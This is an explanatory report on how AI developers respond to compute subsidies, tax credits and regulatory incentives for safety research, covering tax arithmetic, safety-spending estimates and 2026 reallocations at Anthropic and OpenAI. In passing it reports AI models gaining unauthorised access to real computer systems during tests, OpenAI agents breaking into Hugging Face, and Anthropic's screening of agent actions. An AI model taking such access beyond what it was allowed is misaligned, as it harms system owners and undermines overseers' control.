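# How AI developers respond to compute subsidies, tax credits and regulatory incentives for safety

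## What are these incentives, and what counts as a response?

Incentives for artificial intelligence (AI) developers are government measures that make certain work cheaper or legally safer for the companies that build AI, without requiring them to do it. Mandates, by contrast, require companies to act and penalise those that don't. Some incentives target compute, the processing capacity that developers own or rent to train, study and run AI models. Others target safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm, as distinct from capability research, which makes them more powerful.

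Part of the appeal of incentives is political. In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, argues that rewards can pass in Washington while there is little support for prohibitions. Arbel adds that nobody yet knows which safety practices a good mandate would require, and that paying developers to look for them is one way to find out. Whether developers would respond depends a good deal on what the government offers and to whom.

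### Three families of incentive

Governments make compute cheaper for developers by giving them grants to spend on computing, vouchers for credit with a cloud provider, or access to state-funded supercomputers. Through the European Union's EuroHPC programme, for example, start-ups can apply for time on publicly funded supercomputers. An agency usually picks the recipients and can attach conditions to what they do with the machine.

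Any firm that meets the rules can claim tax relief, without having to be selected. A tax credit reduces the tax a firm owes, while a tax deduction reduces its taxable income. Expensing lets a firm deduct the whole cost of an asset or of research in the year it incurs the cost, instead of over several years. The best-known example of tax relief is the US research credit, which dates from 1981. According to CRS's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), a report by the research service of the US Congress, the credit covers researchers' wages, supplies, the running of research facilities and some contract research, but generally not equipment or buildings. An AI developer can therefore claim for its researchers' salaries but generally not for the chips it buys. The credit covers both capability research and safety research. No tax credit reserved for AI safety appears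 to be in force, though ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes one of 25%.

Regulatory incentives offer legal advantages instead of money. A safe harbour protects a firm from some liability or penalty if it meets a stated standard. Regulators can also supervise such a firm more lightly, and governments can open markets to it, for instance by favouring it when they buy AI systems. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) offers similar incentives outside AI through its Voluntary Protection Programs. Worksites that meet OSHA's standard get a flag, a listing on the agency's website and exemption from routine inspections. Arbel cites injury rates roughly 50% below industry averages at these sites. This is weak evidence that the incentives improved safety, because OSHA admits only sites that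 already have good records.

### Why a developer may do too little safety work

Suppose a developer finds a better way to detect dangerous behaviour in a model. It pays the researchers and gives up the compute they use, but once it publishes the method, its rivals can adopt it without paying. The method then comes close to being a public good, which *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) defines as a commodity available to all that one party can use without leaving less for others. If the method prevents an accident, people who never bought the developer's product also benefit. Economists call such a benefit to outsiders a positive externality, and ARI applies the term to safety research on the grounds that the research serves the public without necessarily earning the developer a direct financial return.

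The same argument supports subsidies for research in general. CRS reports that most estimates put society's return on research at two to four times the return to the firm that does it, with one estimate as high as twenty times. None of these estimates is specific to AI safety.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue in *Racing to Safety* (2026) that AI companies keep the rewards of powerful systems while the public carries the gravest risks. Liability law only partly corrects this, because a company has no financial reason to consider damage beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, no single firm could pay for a sufficiently large catastrophe. For scale, the article cites the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

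The textbook remedy is a tax equal to the harm that a firm imposes on others. The economist Joao Guerreiro and his co-authors work out such taxes for AI and find them hard to apply when limited liability protects developers, or when developers and the rest of society disagree about the danger. A subsidy partly avoids the liability problem because the government pays it before anything has gone wrong, but it does not raise the developer's own stake in avoiding a disaster.

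It is debatable how much of the benefit goes to others rather than to the developer. Arbel recalls that Volvo gave away its three-point seat belt in 1959 and became one of the best-known names in the car industry, partly because of its reputation for safety. Ford had offered belts for an extra $9 three years earlier and gained no competitive edge. AI developers may not know which of the two they resemble. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, told prospective investors that the returns on its safety spending are unclear and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

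When firms race, each may spend more on research than is good for all of them together. CRS counts this as a negative spillover, though one that positive spillovers outweigh across the economy. Frontier AI could be an exception. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Above a certain market size, firms in the model race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value, and giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival forward. This is only a model, but it shows why the case for subsidising safety research does not automatically extend to subsidising AI research or compute in general. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a separate model to examine whether cheaper compute leaves developers more or less inclined to spend on safety.

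A hypothetical example shows how a subsidy can address the externality. Suppose a safety project costs $10 million and is worth $8 million to the developer and $12 million to everyone else. Society would gain from the project, but the developer would lose $2 million, so it does not start. A 25% credit lowers the developer's cost to $7.5 million, and the project goes ahead. The credit would be too small if the project were worth only $6 million to the developer. If it were worth $11 million, the developer would do it anyway, and the government would spend $2.5 million without changing the outcome.

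### What a credit or a deduction is worth

If a developer spends $100 million a year on safety research and owes plenty of tax, a 25% credit takes $25 million off its tax bill. An extra 25% deduction would instead let it subtract $125 million from its taxable income rather than $100 million. At the US corporate rate of 21%, the additional $25 million deduction saves $5.25 million in tax. Both measures could be called "25% relief", but the credit is worth nearly five times as much. Expensing is valuable because the firm gets its deduction sooner, though the total it deducts stays the same.

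The headline rates of tax credits can also mislead. The decision to do more research depends on the marginal subsidy rate, which is the share of an extra dollar of spending that the government pays after all the rules are applied. The regular US research credit nominally pays 20% of spending above a base amount. But the base must be at least half of the current year's spending, and CRS notes that nearly all firms are at that minimum. When such a firm spends another dollar, its base rises by 50 cents, so it receives 20% of the other 50 cents, or 10 cents. An alternative version pays 14% of spending above half the average of the previous three years. Spending another dollar today raises that average in each of the next three years, which reduces later credits and leaves an effective rate of about 8%. CRS puts the average across both versions at 8.2%.

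A firm that owes no tax gets nothing this year from the 25% credit or the extra deduction. If the credit is refundable, however, the government pays it out in cash when the firm owes too little tax to use it, so the developer in the example would still receive its $25 million. The ordinary US research credit is not refundable, although CRS lists refundability among the options for reform. A company can carry an unused credit back one year or forward for up to twenty, and an unused deduction adds to a loss that it can set against later profits. At a 10% annual discount rate, though, a $25 million credit first used in five years is worth about $15.5 million today, and it is worth nothing if the company fails before then.

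### Three kinds of firm

How much a developer gains from a tax credit depends on its tax bill, so it helps to separate AI developers by their finances. A hyperscaler is a very large cloud company, such as Alphabet, Amazon or Microsoft, that owns the data centres it uses and rents out. Hyperscalers make large profits and can normally use a credit at once. However, US business credits can cancel at most about three-quarters of a large firm's regular tax bill, and a company that expenses a lot of new equipment may have reduced that bill before it claims any credit.

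Frontier developers with large losses are a different case. Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models, and some have no older, profitable business to fund this work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025 (Jacobs, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*). Its operating loss was $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $12.3 billion in the second (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Trails Anthropic In Q2 Revenue As Growth Slows And Losses Deepen*). Taxable income follows different rules from published accounts, so these figures do not prove that OpenAI owes no tax, but they make a large bill unlikely.

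Firms can change category quickly. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Even the profitable quarter may not have produced a tax bill, because the company had an operating loss of more than $8 billion the year before. Its net loss for the first half of 2026 was much larger, at $80.7 billion, but Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* attributes most of it to an accounting adjustment on financing agreements. The operating loss for the same six months was $693 million.

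Start-ups also tend to lose money, but US law makes provision for small firms that do. The IRS's *Qualified small business payroll tax credit for increasing research activities* explains that a qualifying small business can set up to $500,000 of research credit a year against its payroll taxes. It owes those taxes whether or not it makes a profit, so the credit is close to cash. To qualify, a firm must have gross receipts of no more than $5 million in the current year and none from before the last five tax years. OpenAI is far too big to qualify, and a loss-making firm of its size gets only a credit against tax it may owe in the future.

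Compute grants and regulatory incentives do not depend on tax, so the differences between firms here come mostly from size. Free computing worth $1 million could determine what a start-up can build, but it would make almost no difference to Anthropic, which has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

### Five responses, and how to tell them apart

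Suppose a government introduces a 25% credit for safety research, and a developer's reported safety spending then rises from $100 million to $140 million. The developer may have increased its total spending by hiring more safety researchers and leaving everything else as it was. Or it may have moved people and compute from capability research to safety research within the same budget.

Arbel hopes that incentives will change the mix of safety and capability research. The model is the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Arbel argues that those companies already had money, and that the credit changed where they invested the next dollar. But an incentive can also shift the mix toward capability research. If a government lends a developer a machine for safety experiments that the developer would otherwise have run on its own chips, the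 developer can use those chips for capability research instead.

The incentive may have changed only the timing of the work. Under a 25% credit that applies only to spending above the previous year's, a developer that spends $100 million every year receives nothing. If it delays $40 million of this year's spending until next year, its spending rises from $60 million to $140 million, and it collects 25% of the $80 million increase, or $20 million, for the same two years of research. Temporary incentives encourage the opposite shift, since a firm that expects a credit to lapse has reason to bring work forward.

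A developer might also move its safety work, closing a team in one country and opening one in the country that pays the credit. The second government would see new jobs and research, but the total amount of safety research worldwide would not change.

Finally, the developer may have only relabelled existing work, reclassifying it so that it qualifies for an incentive. AI developers have plenty of room to do this because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, can pass as either safety research or product development. Arbel acknowledges that many safety benchmarks largely track how capable a model is, but he argues that it would be irrational for companies to design elaborate schemes to divert modest safety subsidies into capability research, which they already have every reason to fund. He may be right about diversion, but a company can relabel without diverting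 any money, by continuing the same work and claiming the incentive for more of it.

Economists call the part of subsidised spending that would not have happened without the subsidy "additionality". It cannot be measured by comparing spending before and after a policy. According to Mint, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to almost $9 billion in the first half of 2026. Any compute subsidy that had started in January 2026 would have looked very successful, even if it had no effect. Researchers need to compare what the developer did with what it would have done without the incentive, which they have to estimate because nobody can observe it.

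Many estimates are elasticities, the percentage change in spending that follows a one per cent change in its after-tax cost. CRS reports an elasticity for research of about −1 in older studies and between −2 and −4 in recent ones. Across the full range from −1 to −4, the US research credit raises research spending by 8.6% to 34.3% over what expensing alone would produce. Applying these numbers to safety research at an AI company is an inference, and elasticities calculated from what firms report will overstate the response if some of the increase is other spending relabelled as research.

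How much new research a government gets for its money depends heavily on where in this range the elasticity falls. Ignoring other taxes, if a credit cuts the cost of the $100 million safety budget by 25%, an elasticity of −1 raises spending to $125 million. The government pays $31.25 million for $25 million of new research, and a fifth of the total spending is additional. With an elasticity of −4, spending doubles to $200 million, the government pays $50 million, and half of the spending is additional. Legislators have tried to avoid subsidising research that firms would have done anyway by restricting the US credit to increases in research. CRS concludes that the present design is no better at this than a flat credit on all research. The floor explains much of the failure, because a firm at the floor collects 10 cents on every dollar of research, including the dollars it would have spent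 anyway.

Researchers can get better estimates by comparing firms that an incentive covers with similar firms that it doesn't, such as companies just above and just below a size limit, or companies in neighbouring states with different tax laws. This works when there are hundreds or thousands of firms. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and if a national policy covered all of them from the same day, there would be no similar firms to compare them with.

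## How much do AI developers spend on safety?

Developers disclose little about what they spend on safety. Anthropic has published an estimate for a single week, when safety work used about 6% of its research and development (R&D) compute. OpenAI's public figure is for a shift of compute towards safety, not the total amount that safety work uses. Researchers have also counted the companies' publications, but these counts are a weaker guide to spending than to what a company discusses publicly.

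### Anthropic's estimate

The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026. The post also covers how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI agents (systems that work through long tasks with little human direction) and how the company supervises them. One reason it gives for measuring compute is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Outsiders can check how many chips a company has and how much power they draw. It is harder to check what the chips were used for, which anyone calculating safety's share of compute needs to know.

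Anthropic estimated how much of its R&D compute went to safety during the week of 13–20 July. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), safety here includes alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluation (testing what a model can and will do). R&D compute excludes the chips that answer customers' requests. Safety research would be less than 6% of all the compute Anthropic uses.

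Press accounts disagree about what another number in the post, 12%, measures. Infobae and The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* both report that safety received 12% of the compute used for research by AI agents. A Bloomberg report by Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources go to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research, and Scripps News reports the same. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), 12% of R&D compute went to AI-driven research of any kind, so the figure would not measure safety spending.

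Infobae and The Indian Express are probably right. Bloomberg's range fits their reading, since it also treats both numbers as safety shares that vary with the type of research. Only EconoTimes gives the 12% a different meaning. But "monitoring" is too narrow for a category that includes interpretability, and "computing resources" is too broad for R&D compute. If 12% is the safety share within agents' research, the share in the rest of Anthropic's research must be below 6%. For example, if agents used a quarter of R&D compute, the share in the rest would be 4%.

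The 6% may understate Anthropic's effort. According to The Indian Express, the company calls its figures conservative because it counted as capability work any compute that advanced safety and capability equally. Infobae reports that Anthropic also acknowledges that safety research may need less compute than training frontier models, so a company could employ many safety researchers and still report a low share of compute. This may reconcile the estimate with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive writes that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. He includes informing the public and arguing for regulation, which need hardly any compute.

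One week is a small sample, though. If Anthropic was in the middle of a large training run, capability research would have taken an unusually large share of the total. The week also came before 30 July, when the company reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made over the following month, so the 6% is best read as a baseline from before that summer's incidents. Anthropic also reported the figure itself, although it plans to let independent evaluators monitor such metrics.

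### From a share of compute to a sum of money

Tax credits are based on dollars spent, so a legislator who knows what share of compute goes to safety also needs to know the total spent on compute. Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which about 10% went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training material that AI systems generate), basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million over four quarters and Z.ai $216 million.

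Nobody knows whether any of these companies resembles Anthropic. If each had spent 6% of its R&D compute budget on safety, OpenAI would have spent about $300 million, Z.ai $13 million and MiniMax $8.5 million. A 25% credit would then have been worth $75 million to OpenAI and about $2 million to MiniMax. Anthropic's own compute and infrastructure cost almost $9 billion in the first half of 2026, and 6% of that, about $540 million, is a rough ceiling on what it spent on safety compute. The true figure was presumably lower, because the $9 billion includes the cost of serving customers.

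Compute is also only part of the cost of research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track the capital share of their AI R&D spending, the part that goes to machines rather than people. They argue that existing data, mostly tests of what models can do, may not show whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research. The capital share also affects how much companies benefit from the US research credit, which favours wages over chips. If safety research uses more people and fewer chips than capability research, the credit covers a larger share of its cost.

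### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known commitment on safety compute in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years. This was a fixed amount, and OpenAI's total was growing fast, so the team's share would be smaller than the fifth of OpenAI's compute that many people took the promise to mean. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and used 1,000 units over the next four years, the team's 20 units would be 2% of the total.

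The team seems not to have received even that. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled for compute. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI had published no schedule for providing the compute and no accounts that outsiders could use to check whether it had, so a government that paid a developer based on such a promise would have had little to audit.

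Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that the company was shifting 5 to 10% of its compute towards safety. This can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6%, which is a total share, without knowing how much of its compute OpenAI already spent on safety. The comparison also depends on whether Chen meant all of OpenAI's compute or only the part it uses for research. Even so, the shift would be large. At 5 to 10% of the $5 billion that Denain and Wu estimate for 2024, it would come to $250 million to $500 million a year, and OpenAI's spending has grown since then.

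### Counting publications

Developers disclose little about their spending, so some outsiders look at what the developers publish instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog analysis from January, covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. The author gave each title to a language model, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author then counted each item as safety or not safety and fitted a trend for each company.

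Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell steadily at Anthropic, which many people regard as the most safety-minded of the three. The author suggests that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while the teams behind products such as its coding assistant publish more.

That explanation is plausible, and it shows why publications are a poor guide to spending. A blog post about a new product counts as much as a safety paper that took twenty people a year. DeepMind's index lists research papers, while the other two companies choose what to put on their blogs, and OpenAI appears to be more selective than Anthropic. The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so two or three posts can greatly change its share in a given year. Companies can also hold back research, and that work costs money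 without appearing in any count. Safety researchers at DeepMind told the author that they found it harder to get resources or permission to publish.

If a government rewarded developers according to such a count, they could write up more of the safety work they already do. That would help other developers but would not be new research.

### What counts as safety spending?

Even with better disclosure, it would still be unclear what counts as safety spending. Suppose an interpretability team finds the internal mechanism that makes a model state false things confidently, and the developer uses the discovery to fix it. The model is then both safer and a better product. Anthropic's rule counts work that serves both aims equally as capability, and presumably counts work that is mainly about safety as safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter rule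 for public reports on compute. They would count any compute that helps make models more capable as "capabilities", even if it also improves safety. Their "non-capabilities R&D" includes only research that contributes almost nothing to capability.

The choice of rule can change the total a great deal. For example, a developer might use 4% of its R&D compute on work that helps only safety, 2% on work that is mainly about safety but also improves the product, and 4% on work that serves safety and the product equally. Its safety share would be 4% under Dean and Larsen's rule, 6% under Anthropic's, and 10% if it counted everything with some safety benefit. A tax credit would give the developer good reason to prefer the 10% figure, and tax studies have found relabelling of this kind in other industries.

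In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that no definition can sort every project correctly. They want one that still works when companies relabel their work to avoid the capability category, and they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. A tax authority would want to err in the same direction, because it would then pay for less work that developers had commercial reasons to do. But Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little compute as negligible, which suits a limit on compute but would not suit a wage credit, because a developer could claim a large credit for a hundred researchers who use only a few chips.

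Another reason monitoring is difficult to classify is that it serves both safety and commercial purposes. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to The Indian Express, and it screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August its monitoring system blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. The screening prevents harm, but Anthropic would also be taking a serious commercial risk if it let that many agents work unsupervised. Similarly, software that checks customers' requests for signs of misuse protects both the public and the developer's revenue, since a string of scandals could drive customers away or force a product off the market.

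Dean and Larsen put this checking software in its own category, safeguard classifiers, separate from research and from the compute that serves customers. This seems sensible for incentives too. A government that left monitoring out of its definition of safety would ignore protection that the public relies on, but if it paid for all monitoring, much of the money would go to work that developers need to do anyway to sell their products. A separate category would at least let officials see how much they were spending on monitoring.

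### The reallocations of 2026

Anthropic moved resources towards safety during the second half of 2026 without any incentive of this kind. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes principles for legislation and says that Anthropic has taken voluntary steps towards following them. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, as one of those steps, the company delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Mathur also reports that it had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run models, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders.

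These moves change the mix of safety and capability research because they take people away from building more powerful models. The size of the change is unclear without knowing how many people work on each. The delay is also hard to convert into spending, since chips that aren't training the next model can be used for other work, including other capability research. Some of the effort is also hard to classify. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters to stop thieves from copying its models, and plans to move more research into secure environments to protect its technical secrets. Keeping a dangerous model from criminals is a safety measure, but the same security also protects a valuable asset from competitors.

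Amodei says Anthropic delayed to meet a higher standard, not because of a security incident or a credible worry about one. However, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he had given two reasons in September for slowing down. One was that AI's growing ability to build better AI could take progress beyond human control. The other was a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack. In September it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

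Employees are another possible influence. Transformer reports that more than a thousand people at frontier AI companies signed a statement warning that AI development could accelerate beyond human understanding or control. Amodei argues that recruitment leads companies to copy each other's safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is not persuaded. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice in ways that are not obvious.

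Financial pressure probably worked against these shifts. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays", and the company had been answerable to stock market investors only since 19 November. No subsidy or tax credit for safety appears to have paid for the shifts at either company. The ordinary US research credit treats safety and capability research alike, so it gave neither company a reason to move staff from one to the other.

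So developers can make large changes to their safety work even when its price stays the same. Price may still have an effect, and a subsidy might have led the companies to move more people or move them sooner. Nobody can estimate an elasticity from this episode, because the after-tax cost of safety research did not change.

A modest credit might have added little at Anthropic, however. Suppose each of the 100 employees costs the company $1 million a year. A 25% credit on their pay would be worth $25 million a year, about half a day of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in early 2026. A credit also doesn't compensate the company for the value of the work it gives up. If an hour on a chip costs $2 but would earn the developer $5 in capability research, a 25% credit returns 50 cents of the $5 the developer gives up.

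Price could matter more to a developer that wants to do safety research but can't afford it. Anthropic had raised $81 billion from its stock market listing eleven days before it announced the delay, so it could afford the research.

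## Do tax breaks change how much compute developers buy, or where?

Tax breaks for AI equipment probably have a modest effect on how much compute companies buy and a larger effect on where they put it. In the United States, a 2025 federal tax law lowers the after-tax cost of a server by up to about 3% in any state. Most states also waive their sales tax on servers in large data centres, which can be worth 5% or more. Neither break depends on what the server is used for, so both apply equally to running safety tests and to training a more powerful model.

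### What the 2025 law is worth

Under the standard US depreciation schedule, a firm deducts the cost of a server over five years. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, signed on 4 July 2025, lets the firm deduct the full cost in the year it starts using the server. According to the IRS (2026), this rule is permanent and covers qualifying property acquired after 19 January 2025. It helps less with a data centre's shell, which a firm normally has to write off over 39 years.

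The law also lets firms once again deduct the full cost of research done in the United States in the year they incur it. Since 2022, they had been required to spread that deduction over five years. They must still spread the cost of research done abroad over fifteen years.

At a 21% tax rate, a firm that expenses a $100 server saves $21 at once, so the server costs it $79. On the standard schedule, the firm deducts $20 in the first year, $32 in the second and the other $48 over the following four. At a 7% discount rate, these deductions are worth about $89 today and save $18.70 in tax, so the server costs about $81.30. Expensing therefore cuts the server's cost by $2.30, or just under 3%.

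The actual change in 2025 was smaller, because firms could already deduct part of the cost immediately. According to Thomson Reuters' *IRS Provides Guidance on Post-OBBB Bonus Depreciation*, the old rules allowed a 40% first-year deduction for equipment bought in 2025, and this deduction was due to end for most property in 2027. Compared with the 40% rule, the new law cut the cost of a server by about 1.7%.

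Expensing is worth more for costs that firms would otherwise deduct slowly. On the same assumptions, it lowers the cost of domestic research by almost 4%. For equipment otherwise deducted over 15 years, such as some gas turbines, it lowers the cost by about 8%. A company that builds its own power supply for a data centre therefore gets a bigger percentage discount on such turbines than on the chips.

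A developer that makes losses may gain nothing from expensing. If it first owes tax in the sixth year after buying a server, it will have built up $100 of deductions by then under either expensing or the standard schedule. Many developers rent their compute from cloud companies, which own the servers and take the deduction. These developers benefit only if the cloud company passes on some of the saving.

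### A small discount in a boom

At an elasticity of −1, a 3% discount raises purchases by about 3%. Spending on data centres has been growing far faster than that. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) puts investment by operators in the state at $32.0 billion in the year to June 2024 and $48.6 billion in the year to June 2025, an increase of 52%. Trump signed the law four days after the second year ended. Some companies may have bought equipment in anticipation, but a 3% discount could explain only a small part of the increase.

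Even a 3% response to a tax break would add about $3 billion of servers to planned purchases of $100 billion. The tax break would cost the government about $2.4 billion in today's money. Nobody could detect the increase in the companies' totals, because their plans change by more than that from one quarter to the next.

The companies' tax savings don't show how much extra they invested either. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, Meta told investors to expect significantly lower federal tax payments because of the law. It also narrowed its forecast for capital spending that year from $66–72 billion to $70–72 billion and predicted larger growth in 2026. Meta attributed that growth to its need for more compute. The tax savings may have made the spending easier to finance, but Meta did not present them as the reason.

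### The 2017 tax cut

Economists have much better evidence on an earlier law, the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017, which lowered the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and for several years let firms deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. *Lessons from the Biggest Business Tax Cut in US History* (Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, 2024) estimates that the law raised corporate investment in physical assets by about 11%.

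Their evidence comes from corporate tax returns. The law changed the incentive to invest by different amounts for different firms, depending on factors such as the equipment they used and how much they earned abroad. The researchers could therefore compare firms whose incentives changed a lot with those whose incentives changed little. In a related paper with Matthew Smith, they found that a firm with the average tax change raised its domestic investment by about 20% relative to a firm with no change. They also conclude that expensing produced more investment per dollar of lost revenue than the lower tax rate did, because a lower rate also rewards profits on equipment bought years ago, while expensing rewards only new purchases.

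The 11% figure probably overstates the 2025 law's effect on AI. It is the effect of the whole 2017 package, which cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, while the 2025 law left that rate unchanged. A deduction is also worth less at a lower tax rate. At 35%, expensing would have cut the cost of a five-year server by 5.6% compared with the standard schedule, about twice the cut at 21%. The 2017 estimates also cover thousands of firms in ordinary industries, most of which could order more equipment and expect to receive it.

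### OpenAI's request for a 35% credit

Chip manufacturers get a much larger federal subsidy. Congress created the advanced manufacturing investment credit in 2022 as part of the CHIPS Act. The credit originally covered 25% of the cost of building and equipping semiconductor factories, and the 2025 law raised that to 35%.

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to help extend this credit to AI data centres, AI server production, the supply chain for chip manufacturing, and electricity grid parts such as transformers. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, made the request in a letter to the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He argued that a broader credit would lower the cost of capital, reduce risk for early investors and attract private money to relieve bottlenecks. Much of the letter is about competition with China, which by Lehane's figures added 429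 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States.

This credit would cut a profitable developer's server costs by 35%, roughly twelve times the effect of expensing. The government would pay $35 of a $100 server, and the firm could deduct the other $65, leaving an after-tax cost of about $51 instead of $79. The chip credit is also refundable, so OpenAI could have used it immediately despite its losses.

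It is less clear how much compute the credit would have added. Lehane wrote that Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, already had more than $400 billion of investment planned over three years and was ahead of schedule. If all of that had qualified, the credit would have been worth $140 billion for sites that OpenAI intended to build anyway. But it might have saved some sites that would otherwise have gone unbuilt for lack of finance.

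Sam Altman repeated the request publicly in November, according to Business Day (2025). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) describes it as one of several ways OpenAI was exploring government support for the industry's building programme. Congress set the scope of the credit, so a change would probably need legislation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks U.S. to expand CHIPS Act tax credit*. The request also met opposition in Congress. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website criticises OpenAI for trying to use a credit meant for rebuilding chip supply chains to subsidise its own data centres. No extension to data centres appears to have become law.

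### Who keeps the subsidy when equipment is scarce?

Lehane's letter also gives a reason to doubt that the credit would have paid for many more data centres. He reported that buyers often had to wait more than two years for critical equipment because American manufacturers couldn't keep up with demand. When manufacturers can't produce more, a subsidy for buyers can end up with the sellers.

Suppose manufacturers can make 1,000 transformers this year, and data-centre companies will buy all of them at $1 million each. If the government then pays 35% of the price, each company can bid up to $1.54 million before its own cost returns to $1 million. Because there still aren't enough transformers for everyone, the companies bid the price up to about that level. They still get only 1,000 transformers, and the subsidy goes to the manufacturers through the higher price.

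Austan Goolsbee found a milder version of this in *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods* (1998), which tracked the prices of many types of equipment as the US government introduced, changed and withdrew investment tax credits. A 10% credit raised equipment prices by 3.5 to 7.0%, so manufacturers captured between about a third and two-thirds of it. The effect lasted several years and was largest for equipment with long order backlogs, few imports and many buyers who could claim the credit.

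Christopher House and Matthew Shapiro (2008), however, found little sign that prices rose under the temporary expensing rules of the early 2000s, even though investment in the favoured equipment increased. Whether prices rise therefore seems to depend on how easily manufacturers can expand.

Much of what a data centre needs fits Goolsbee's description. Transformers have long backlogs. A few firms supply the most advanced AI chips and their memory, and new chip factories take years to build. Most of the largest buyers are profitable American companies that can use a tax deduction. If supply and demand are equally responsive to price, manufacturers would capture about half of the 3% discount from expensing, and purchases would rise by about 1.5% rather than 3%. While supply is fixed, purchases would not rise.

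Chips differ importantly from the equipment Goolsbee studied because manufacturers sell them all over the world. A US tax break can draw chips away from buyers in other countries, so American compute may rise even if the world total does not. Some suppliers may also keep prices steady and make customers wait. Buyers at the front of the queue then keep the subsidy, but it doesn't lead to more equipment being made.

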